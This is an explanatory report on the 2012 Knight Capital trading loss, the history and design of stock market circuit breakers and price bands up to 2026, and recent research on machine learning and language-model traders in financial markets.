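Knight had its first warning 89 minutes before the market opened. Its router was processing some customers' orders for pre-market trading, which were separate from the 212 orders that later caused the losses. When the router processed these orders, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by the 9:30 opening.

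Nobody acted on the messages. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Even someone who read them would have needed to know that Power Peg should no longer have been on any server, and the word "disabled" may have sounded reassuring. Harold Brown had worried after the NORAD alarms that officers might learn to ignore a true warning, and Knight's staff were already in the habit of not reading the kind of message that contained one.

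### A repair that spread the fault

Once the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building up but could not tell where it was coming from. The router stayed connected to the market while they searched for the cause. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that staff looked through eight sets of software before they found it.

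In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, presumably because going back to the previous version is a common first step when a new release seems faulty. But customers' orders were still arriving with the reused flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those seven servers too. Returning to the old software would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped accepting the flagged orders.

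Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, reported that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12 per cent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it by the third. It peaked at six times the average at 9:58. This pattern would fit the attempted repair having spread the fault from one server to eight, but the SEC did not say when the repair took place.

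### Why no limit stopped the router

Knight had an account, called the 33 Account, for trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The extra shares went there, so Knight's own records showed from the start that something was wrong. The account had a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, a pace that would have passed the limit in under a second. Trading began more slowly, but the positions almost certainly passed the limit within a few minutes.

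Exceeding the limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after trades were made. It raised no automatic alarm and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and on 1 August its reports were inaccurate. Other accounts at Knight were better protected, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses grew too large.

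Knight checked orders for mistakes before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders leaving it. A price cap, set at 9.5 per cent beyond the best available bid or offer, did not cover the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a kind of check NORAD had also lacked before June 1980.

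### How trading stopped

The SEC did not explain in its order who finally stopped the router, or how. According to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, Knight employees and exchange officials noticed the erratic orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers, but nobody at the firm could stop the program for more than half an hour. A press report relayed by Slashdot, based on unnamed sources, put the exchange's first call at about 9:35. Officials then called several more times before deciding to shut the firm off. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which its author calls a second- or third-hand account, someone flipped a kill switch at 10:15.

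These accounts are hard to reconcile in detail. Volume on the exchange fell sharply after 9:58 and was near normal by 10:15, so if a switch did end the episode at 10:15, most of the excess trading had already happened. People at Knight or the exchange probably stopped the trading, since the SEC found no automatic control that could have.

Disconnecting the router would have limited the loss even before anyone understood the fault, but Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should do this. A market maker that disconnects loses business and may leave customers waiting, so staff without clear instructions have a reason to keep looking for the cause instead.

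### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted the market access rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. The rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges, whether for customers or for themselves.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks on orders before they entered the router, but no adequate check on those leaving it |
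| Controls that block orders once the firm exceeds a preset amount of capital | Position limits and a monitoring screen, neither of which could block orders from the router |
| A written description of the controls | A document that omitted a whole trading desk until July 2012 |
| Regular reviews of how well the controls work | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in the router |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

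The wording of the certificate was a drafting error, and the chief executive believed that Knight was complying. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. This review could not reveal the most serious gap, which was a missing control, because it covered only the controls Knight already had.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty. During the incident, it had lost about that much every 70 seconds. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The SEC's order also covered short-selling violations, because Knight had sold shares it did not own without labelling the sales correctly or arranging to borrow the shares. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

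The SEC named three simple precautions that could have prevented the accident. A second technician could have checked the installation, Knight could have treated the emails as alerts, and programmers could have retested Power Peg when they moved its counter in 2005. Each would have addressed one mistake. A limit on the firm's total exposure, connected to the router, would have cut the loss even if nobody had remembered that Power Peg existed. It could not have prevented the first wrong orders, but it is the more valuable safeguard because it also works against unforeseen faults.

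In October 2011, ten months before the collapse, Knight used test data to rehearse disaster recovery over a weekend. On Monday morning one of its desks was still using the data to produce live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. As at NORAD in November 1979, test data had entered a live system. Knight changed how that one system worked and added an item to a checklist, but it missed the chance to check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

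Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, later blamed "knuckleheads" in the technology department, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*. Like blaming NORAD's false alarms on a cheap chip, this explanation overlooks the missing safeguards. A technician did miss a server, but managers had left the firm without a second check, a working exposure limit or a plan for disconnecting.

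Perrow wanted investigators to rule out plain negligence before they called something a "normal accident", and at Knight they could not. The firm broke a rule that had been in force for more than a year and that required the controls it lacked. In other respects the collapse resembles a normal accident, because the leftover code, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless alone but combined in a system that made about 1,500 trades a second.

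### Six cancelled stocks and a weekend rescue

Knight's loss would have been much smaller if the exchange had cancelled all the mistaken trades. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012) reported irregular trading in 148 stocks, slightly fewer than the 154 the SEC later counted. The exchange cancelled trades in only six. According to a trader notice quoted by NPR (2012), it cancelled trades priced at least 30 per cent away from the day's opening price.

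Knight wanted more trades cancelled, but the SEC held to the rules it had adopted after the Flash Crash, according to *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012), a post by the advocacy group Better Markets that cites the Wall Street Journal. The decision nearly destroyed Knight, but it was fair to the other traders. Many had bought or sold in good faith, and some had probably traded again since, so cancelling their original trades would have moved part of Knight's loss onto them.

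Knight could not keep the shares and wait for better prices either. Advanced Trading relayed a newspaper report that the position would have prevented the firm from opening the next day, because regulators require brokers to hold capital against the shares they own. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount. By 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) had announced that it had exited the whole position at a loss of about $440 million before tax. It later raised the figure for the trading loss to $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*, which is why newspapers from August 2012 give a lower figure than the SEC.

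Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Over the weekend its managers negotiated with possible rescuers, and on Monday 6 August six firms put in $400 million. They were the investment banks Jefferies and Stephens, the brokerages Stifel and TD Ameritrade, the investment company Blackstone, and Getco, a high-speed trading firm. Under the terms set out in A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*, they received stock that they could convert into Knight shares at $1.50 each, which would give them about 73 per cent of the company. The conversion price was well below Friday's closing price of $4.05.

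The New York Stock Exchange made an exception to its rules so the money could arrive before Monday's opening. According to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Notice Regarding Capital Infusion Transaction* (2012), Knight believed that without the money, it could not be sure its trading partners would keep supporting it.

Knight survived but soon lost its independence. Getco offered to buy it in November, when Knight's shares traded at about $3.40, down from $13.50 earlier in the year, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital jumps on Getco buyout offer* (2012). The two firms combined as KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013.

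### Why the damage stayed with one firm

The mistaken trades moved some share prices sharply. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. *The Rogue Algorithm and Its Discontents* (Sağlam, Bogousslavsky and Collin-Dufresne, 2015) found that the stocks in which Knight built up large positions became much less liquid that day, though the cost of trading them soon returned to normal. The market as a whole hardly reacted. The S&P 500 closed 0.3 per cent lower, according to the Daily Maverick.

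One reason is that Knight's mistakes nearly cancelled out. Its customers had sent orders both to buy and to sell, so the router pushed some shares up and others down. Overall, Knight bought only about $350 million more in shares than it sold. The fund company's sale in 2010, by contrast, had pushed the whole market in one direction. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, also credited new circuit breakers for individual stocks, in a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012).

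The fault was also easier to contain because it lay within one firm. The episode did not depend on errors by the firms that traded with Knight, and disconnecting Knight was enough to end it. Disconnecting any single firm might not have ended the 2010 crash.

Knight could still have severely harmed the wider market if it had run out of capital. When a broker cannot pay for its trades, other firms go unpaid and may stop dealing with one another until they know who is safe. The Wall Street Journal article that Better Markets quoted cited experts who thought regulators were more concerned about Knight's capital loss than about the Flash Crash. Knight's own capital barely covered the loss. Another 40 minutes at the same pace would have cost it a further $400 million, as much as the entire rescue.

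The rescuers stepped in to protect a supplier, and they got most of the company cheaply. Knight handled 29 per cent of individual investors' share trading in the United States. Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor* reported that Stifel sent Knight 38 per cent of its market orders in New York-listed shares and TD Ameritrade sent 9 per cent.

The market could probably have managed if Knight had failed. Several large brokers had stopped sending it orders after the accident and found other firms to fill them. TD Ameritrade's chief executive called Knight "one of many order routing destinations". In an orderly closure, employees would have lost jobs and shareholders would have lost money, but other firms would not necessarily have failed.

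That judgment depends on the calm conditions of August 2012. Goldman Sachs was willing to take billions of dollars of unwanted shares, six investors could provide $400 million in a weekend, and brokers who stopped using Knight could send their orders to other firms. On an afternoon like 6 May 2010, with market makers already withdrawing, Knight would have had to sell into a market with few buyers. Its loss would probably have been larger, and potential rescuers would have been worrying about their own positions.

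## Circuit breakers and other market safeguards, 1987 to 2026

Since 1988, US exchanges have had rules for halting the whole market, adopted after the Dow fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987. Market-wide halts are needed because disconnecting one firm, which was enough in Knight's case, does not work when many firms are selling by similar rules.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Many large investors at the time used portfolio insurance, a set of rules for selling shares or index futures as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. They aimed to limit losses for less than the price of a contract that guaranteed a minimum value. Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, an account by a member of the task force that studied the crash, says investors were hedging $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way.

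A simplified version of the rule shows how much selling it could cause. Suppose a fund has $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash, and does not want its total value to fall below $80 million. It holds $4 of shares for every $1 it is worth above that floor. If share prices fall 10 per cent, the fund is worth $92 million, which is $12 million above the floor, so it may hold only $48 million of shares. Its shares are now worth $72 million, so it must sell $24 million of them. If funds together worth $60 billion before the fall all followed this rule, they would have to sell $14.4 billion of shares at the same time.

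The insured funds often sold index futures, which were cheaper and quicker to trade than shares. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes the "Cascade Theory", perhaps the most widely held explanation of the crash. On this view, the funds' selling pushed futures prices below the value of the shares in the index. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which lowered share prices and forced the insured funds to sell again.

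Staff at the futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), disputed this, arguing that the theory relied on assumptions that might not match how people traded. They thought it described, at most, a brief realignment of futures and share prices after investors had already changed their minds about what shares were worth. Heavy falls in London and Tokyo, where few investors used portfolio insurance, support the CFTC's view of the cause. But the selling rules could still have made the fall faster and deeper.

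A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady, a former senator, gave the selling more weight. It found that a few portfolio insurers and mutual funds had encouraged aggressive traders by selling so heavily (Los Angeles Times, 1988). It recommended "circuit-breaker mechanisms" such as price limits and coordinated halts (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St*, 1988). According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, a timed halt would give traders a chance to clear their heads, which might stop prices from overshooting, but nobody expected it to turn a falling market around.

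### Why the 2010 crash triggered no halt

US exchanges have changed the thresholds several times. The history in the table comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchange officials and advisers from large trading and investment firms.

| Adopted | Fall that halted trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 Dow points (then 12%); 400 points (19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
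| January 1997 | 350 Dow points (5.4%); 550 points (8.5%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% of the Dow | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours; rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

The thresholds were set in points, so as the Dow rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to halt trading. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points, only 4.54 per cent, set off the first halt. After trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and the exchanges closed for the day. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had been running out, and the exchanges adopted much wider thresholds the following April.

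Those thresholds were in force on 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent threshold, but that threshold had stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund company began its sale. After that, only a 20 per cent fall could have halted the market.

### The present market-wide thresholds

Today's thresholds are percentage falls in the S&P 500, which covers far more companies than the Dow, from the previous day's close. The 7 and 13 per cent thresholds apply from 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day. The 20 per cent threshold applies until the market closes.

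The S&P 500 closed at 7,688.62 on 4 November 2026, which set the next day's circuit-breaker thresholds at about 7,150, 6,689 and 6,151. On 5 November it fell 4.36 per cent, its worst day since April 2025, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026). It closed about 200 points above the first threshold.

### Price bands for single shares

After the 2010 crash, the SEC banned stub quotes and approved circuit breakers that paused trading in an individual share after a large price move. The exchanges later replaced these breakers with the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which blocks trades outside a moving price band.

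Two data processors, which combine prices from all the exchanges, calculate the bands around a reference price, usually the average price of trades over the past five minutes. For companies in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, another index of large firms, the band normally extends 5 per cent above and below that price. For most other shares above $3, it extends 10 per cent. The 5 per cent bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

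Suppose a large company's shares have a reference price of $40. The lower band is 5% below that, at $38, and the upper band is 5% above, at $42. Exchanges can still display a one-cent bid like the one at which Accenture shares sold in 2010, but nobody can trade at that price. If sellers lower the best ask to $38, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers take every share offered at that price or the sellers cancel their offers. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which it can extend by another five, and then reopens it with an auction.

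Because the bands move, they stop sudden falls but not slow ones. If a share loses 1 per cent a minute, the five-minute average stays about 2.5 per cent above the latest price. The processors also keep the old reference price until the new average differs by at least 1 per cent, so the gap can grow to about 3.5 per cent, which is still inside the band. At this rate a share could lose about 45 per cent in an hour without triggering a pause.

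### Cancelled trades, kill switches and testing

In 2010 the exchanges chose the threshold for cancelling trades only after the crash had happened, but the thresholds are now fixed in advance. During normal hours, a mistaken trade in a single stock generally has to be at least 10 per cent away from the reference price to be cancelled if the stock costs up to $25, 5 per cent if it costs more than $25 and up to $50, and 3 per cent above that. For an event affecting 20 or more stocks, the threshold is 30 per cent, the figure the New York Stock Exchange used in Knight's case. Since 2022, exchanges have mostly let trades inside the price bands stand.

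A kill switch lets a firm or an exchange stop a trading system's orders at once, usually by cancelling waiting orders and blocking new ones. Large US exchanges offer kill switches to the firms that trade on them. The market access rule requires controls that can block orders, but it doesn't specifically require a kill switch. Someone still has to decide to use a manual switch, and ten minutes of hesitation at Knight's average rate of loss would have cost $100 million.

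Exchanges and firms also rehearse market-wide halts. The data processors run four tests a year, and each exchange must join at least two. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group wanted every exchange to require its most important member firms to take part in one test a year and to confirm that they could, or had tried to, receive the halt messages and trade normally afterwards. The SEC approved duties of this kind in 2022, when it made the market-wide rules permanent. Earlier, while preparing a 2019 rehearsal, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20 per cent fall, and they agreed on one procedure in March 2020.

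US exchanges are also preparing to trade at night, when there are fewer buyers. The SEC approved Nasdaq's 23-hour trading day in April 2026, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading*. It has also approved temporary price bands for the night, but they are much wider than the daytime ones. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026) gives the protected hours as 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and says the exchanges expected the data processors to start preparing for longer hours on 6 December. In their LULD Plan proposal, the exchanges described fixed bands based on prices 20 per cent above and below two reference points. A 20 per cent band around $40 would allow trades from $32 to $48.

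### How Europe differs

The European Union has no equivalent of the three market-wide thresholds. Its main trading law, MiFID II, has required exchanges since 2018 to be able to halt or limit trading after a large price move, but each exchange sets its own thresholds. Exchanges typically pause trading in a single share and hold a short auction. Traders may not know the exact threshold in advance, which makes it harder to rush to sell before a halt. However, a share can stop trading on one exchange and continue on another.

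European rules are stricter about trading algorithms. Firms must test their algorithms before using them and have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders.

### Funds without prices, August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy set off heavy selling. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-mini fell to its 5 per cent limit before the share market opened. That day the exchanges paused trading in single shares and funds 1,278 times. Of those pauses, 1,058 involved just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

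Partly because of the New York Stock Exchange's own precautions against a sharp fall, nearly half of the shares that funds held did not start trading at the opening. As in 2010, traders lacked reliable share prices for valuing the funds, and the prices of many funds fell below their bands.

The pauses then slowed the recovery. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that limits on a fund's reopening price had held back its rebound. The bands also block sharp rises, and *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) found that 60 per cent of the pauses came as prices were climbing back from their lows. A critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said five minutes was often too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some funds paused again soon after reopening.

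The missing share prices do not fully explain the disruption. Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time that morning, yet a large fund that tracks them was also extremely volatile. Trading in about 80 per cent of exchange-traded products did not pause. Exchanges later allowed longer pauses and wider limits on reopening prices.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

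After the first halt, prices had to fall only another two percentage points to close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had a strong reason to hurry when trading resumed. But China's currency was weakening that week and investors expected large shareholders to start selling soon, so prices might have fallen steeply even without the rule.

### The four US halts of March 2020

The current US circuit breakers were first triggered at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on four days within a fortnight.

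| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% fall | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

These falls happened because investors were selling in response to the pandemic and, on 9 March, a collapse in oil prices. No software fault caused them. Each time, the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending.

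Futures trading stopped later. CME did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff listened to a conference call with the other exchanges and stopped trading by hand, about a minute after the market reached each threshold. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. That was a small number for such a busy market, but a minute's delay can matter in a fast crash. In the 2010 crash, the E-mini fell 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

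CME later changed its rules so that futures reopen five minutes before shares, which gives share traders a price to work from. It also widened its overnight limit for futures from 5 to 7 per cent to match the share market.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares, but typed the value into the box for the number of units and created a $444 billion basket of 349 European stocks, according to The Trade's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. These figures imply that each unit was worth about $7,650.

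Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell it in portions over the rest of the day, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount, when the trader cancelled the order. Pop-up messages had warned the trader about the order's size, but poor design let the trader override them, according to Better Regulation.

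Several European share indices fell sharply but briefly during the incident. The FCA noted the coincidence but did not say that Citigroup had caused the falls, according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks in Britain, fined it another £33.9 million, partly for lacking effective controls on algorithmic trading (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

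Unlike Knight's router, Citigroup's system had limits that could block orders. They blocked more than half of the mistaken order but let through the rest, which was still more than 3,000 times the intended size. The algorithm traded slowly enough for the trader to cancel more than 99 per cent of that remainder.

### Forced crypto sales in October 2025

Many cryptocurrency exchanges let customers hold positions worth many times the money they put up. A customer with $1,000 and a $10,000 position in bitcoin loses everything if the price falls 10 per cent. The exchange's computer therefore sells the position before that point, which can push the price down and force the sale of other customers' positions. Portfolio insurance had a similar effect, but here the exchange makes the sale and the customer cannot stop it.

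On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, cryptocurrency exchanges closed about $19 billion of customers' leveraged positions within a day, according to press reports. The exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading, and arbitrageurs struggled to keep prices in line between them. A token called USDe, designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance customers who had used USDe as security could lose their positions because of the price on that exchange alone.

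### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea used its market-wide circuit breaker more often in 2026 than in all previous years combined. The Korea Exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8 per cent below the previous close for a minute, with further thresholds at 15 and 20 per cent. According to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026), the halt on 7 July was the sixth that year and the twelfth ever. The halt on 6 November was the tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

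The exchange also has a "sidecar", which pauses only program trading. According to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), it lasts five minutes and takes effect when KOSPI 200 futures have been down at least 5 per cent for a minute. On 7 July the exchange used the sidecar at 10:23 a.m. but still had to halt the whole market at 1:51 p.m. A pause in program selling could do little for long if investors wanted to sell anyway.

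By 23 November, the KOSPI was 48 per cent below its June high, according to IBTimes Australia's *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). Investors feared that the AI boom, which had lifted South Korea's chipmakers, had peaked. The trading halts may have made some days more orderly, but they could not prevent a long decline that investors thought was justified.

US funds that hold Korean shares can keep trading during a halt in Seoul, and UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) warned that their prices may then drift from the value of those shares. The planned US night session would overlap with most of Seoul's trading day, so market makers could more often face the problem they faced in August 2015.

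### The magnet effect

Critics of circuit breakers argue that a threshold can attract prices like a magnet. As prices near it, investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell early, which makes the halt more likely. In 2016 a committee advising the SEC cited China's experience and recommended raising the first US threshold from 7 back to 10 per cent.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group rejected that advice after examining the March 2020 halts. On all four days, the S&P 500 fell further after the halt but its loss never reached 13 per cent, which the group took as a sign that investors were settling on a price unrelated to either threshold. This is weak evidence about the 7 per cent threshold, because a magnet effect would appear before the halt. Since the exchanges introduced the current price bands, the index had fallen at least 6 per cent on only five days, and on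 four of them it went on to fall 7 per cent. Either a magnet effect or ordinary panic could explain that pattern.

Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, too soon to show how traders behave as prices near a threshold. The halt on 18 March is more useful because prices had been falling for about two hours. In the minutes before it, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to January's level for most kinds of shares and funds. If traders had been rushing to sell, buyers would probably have been scarcer. This is evidence against a strong magnet effect at 7 per cent, though it comes from only one afternoon.

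*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examined what happened after the halts. It used records of individual trades in a difference-in-differences design, which isolates the effect of an event by comparing how much two groups change over the same period. Right after trading resumed, prices moved more and the gap between bid and ask was wider. But the halts increased trading and especially supported purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concluded that they helped stabilize the market.

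The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, used detailed trade and quote data from the same four days. It found that, on average, returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Investment Executive reported that it also found wider gaps between bid and ask prices, as the other study had. Exchanges have an interest in showing that their own rules work, but the two studies' findings broadly agree. Neither study could show what would have happened on those days without a halt, and central banks and governments were also intervening that month.

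The clearest signs of a magnet effect come from rules whose second threshold was close to the first and closed the market for the day. The two thresholds were 2 percentage points apart in China and less than 3 apart in New York in October 1997. After the 1997 halt, many in the industry thought this design had added to the selling. Under current US rules, the first two thresholds are 6 percentage points apart, and the second triggers only another 15-minute halt. Sellers therefore have less reason to hurry, at least until the market approaches the 20 per cent threshold, which no decline has yet triggered.

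### Which errors the safeguards catch

The present rules work best against a sudden, large error in the price of a single share. They would have prevented the one-cent trades of 6 May 2010. They would probably also have halted the whole market that afternoon, because the 7 per cent threshold now applies until 3:25 p.m.

Price bands are much less likely to catch an error spread across many shares. Citigroup's $1.4 billion of sales averaged about $4 million for each of the 349 stocks, often too little to push a large company's shares outside a band. Knight's loss was about 7 per cent of the unwanted positions it ended up with, and a loss of that size can build up over 45 minutes while the bands move with the price. The market-wide thresholds could not help either, because Knight's purchases and sales largely offset each other, so errors of this kind have to be caught by limits inside the firm.

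Rules triggered by price moves also take effect whether a fall is justified or caused by a faulty program. In March 2020 this did little harm, since investors mainly needed time to absorb the news. After a software fault, someone must find the faulty program or disconnect the firm before trading resumes, and at Knight that took about three times as long as a US market-wide halt.

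## AI in trading and the limits of market safeguards

Faulty programs may become harder to find as trading firms replace fixed rules with machine learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from data. Firms have used machine learning to forecast prices for years. More recently they have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly to read and summarise text. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or an account. An agent with a trading account could choose a share and place the order itself.

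### How trading firms use AI

Machine learning is now widespread in algorithmic trading, according to *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator. Fully autonomous trading by AI agents is still uncommon, and people usually design the approvals it has to pass.

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body, asked practitioners how they use machine learning. Its report *AI in Trading* (2026) found that machine learning most often supplies one input to a larger system, such as a forecast of trading volume, and an ordinary program then splits the order and sends it. Some firms use AI closer to the market, for example to choose between exchanges. A language model may turn news into a trading signal, but it is too slow to help execute orders, and the FMSB knew of no generative AI being used to trade directly.

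The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability similarly said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB review, so her account does not independently confirm it. The FMSB's members also have an interest in showing that their controls are adequate.

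Regulators have little data of their own. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, told the G20 that authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking the risks of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Correlations between firms' trading were among the hardest things to monitor.

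### Similar models, similar mistakes

Suppose 20 market makers each have a 30 per cent chance of withdrawing during a sudden fall. On average, six withdraw. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 withdraw at once is about 1 in 29 billion. If all 20 follow the same model and it gives them the same answer, the chance that they all withdraw is 30 per cent. The average is still six and each firm's own chance is still 30 per cent, so a regulator who examined the firms one at a time would see no difference.

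Real firms fall between these extremes, because they may use the same model with different data, goals and limits. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to prices. A market can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, provided their errors are independent, but programs that learn from similar data may make the same errors. Portfolio insurers in 1987 sold together without any AI, but each had knowingly adopted the same kind of rule, whereas two firms with similar models may not know that their models are similar.

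Firms with different models can also react together if they receive the same false information. In April 2025 an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 swung from a 4.7 per cent loss to a 3.4 per cent gain, before the White House denied the claim. AFM cites the episode as an example of trading models amplifying a rumour, but human traders were also reading the post, and nobody has established how much of the buying came from programs. The US market-wide circuit breakers could not have stopped the rise, because they respond only to falls.

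### Markets made of language-model traders

Researchers have begun to let language models trade with one another to test whether they would make markets less stable. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) repeated an older experiment, using 15 different models in place of the human participants. Six traders forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and their forecasts determined its price. The asset paid an average of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5 per cent, so its true value was 3 / 0.05, or 60.

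The price in each period was the average forecast for the next period plus 3, with the total divided by 1.05. If all six traders forecast the true value of 60, the price would be 60. If all six forecast 120, the price would be about 117, so even a forecast of twice the true value would nearly come true. Traders earned more the closer their forecasts were to the actual price, regardless of the true value.

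Saxena and colleagues counted a market as having a bubble when its price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table shows some of the markets in which all six traders were of the same kind. The average peaks are calculated from the overpricing the researchers reported.

| Traders | Markets run | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the older experiment | 6 | 83% | 790 |
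| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 100% | 913 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 | 100% | 919 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 15 | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 6 | 0% | 60 |

These results complicate the fear that traders using similar models will destabilize markets, because the outcome depended on which model they shared. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash made a perfectly stable market, while six copies of o3-mini produced a bubble every time.

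Mixing different models did not reliably prevent bubbles. The researchers ran 50 markets with six different models, only two of which formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. Bubbles appeared in about half of the mixed markets, sometimes after a long calm period.

The more capable models joined the bubbles because doing so earned them more. When Saxena and colleagues put a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B, the added model began by forecasting 60, lost earnings, and switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 535.5 points per period out of a possible 1,300, compared with 320.1 for GPT-5 Mini. Gemini-3-Flash also made price swings worse, whereas GPT-5 Mini dampened them, so a firm choosing between the two on past earnings would have picked the model that destabilised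 the market.

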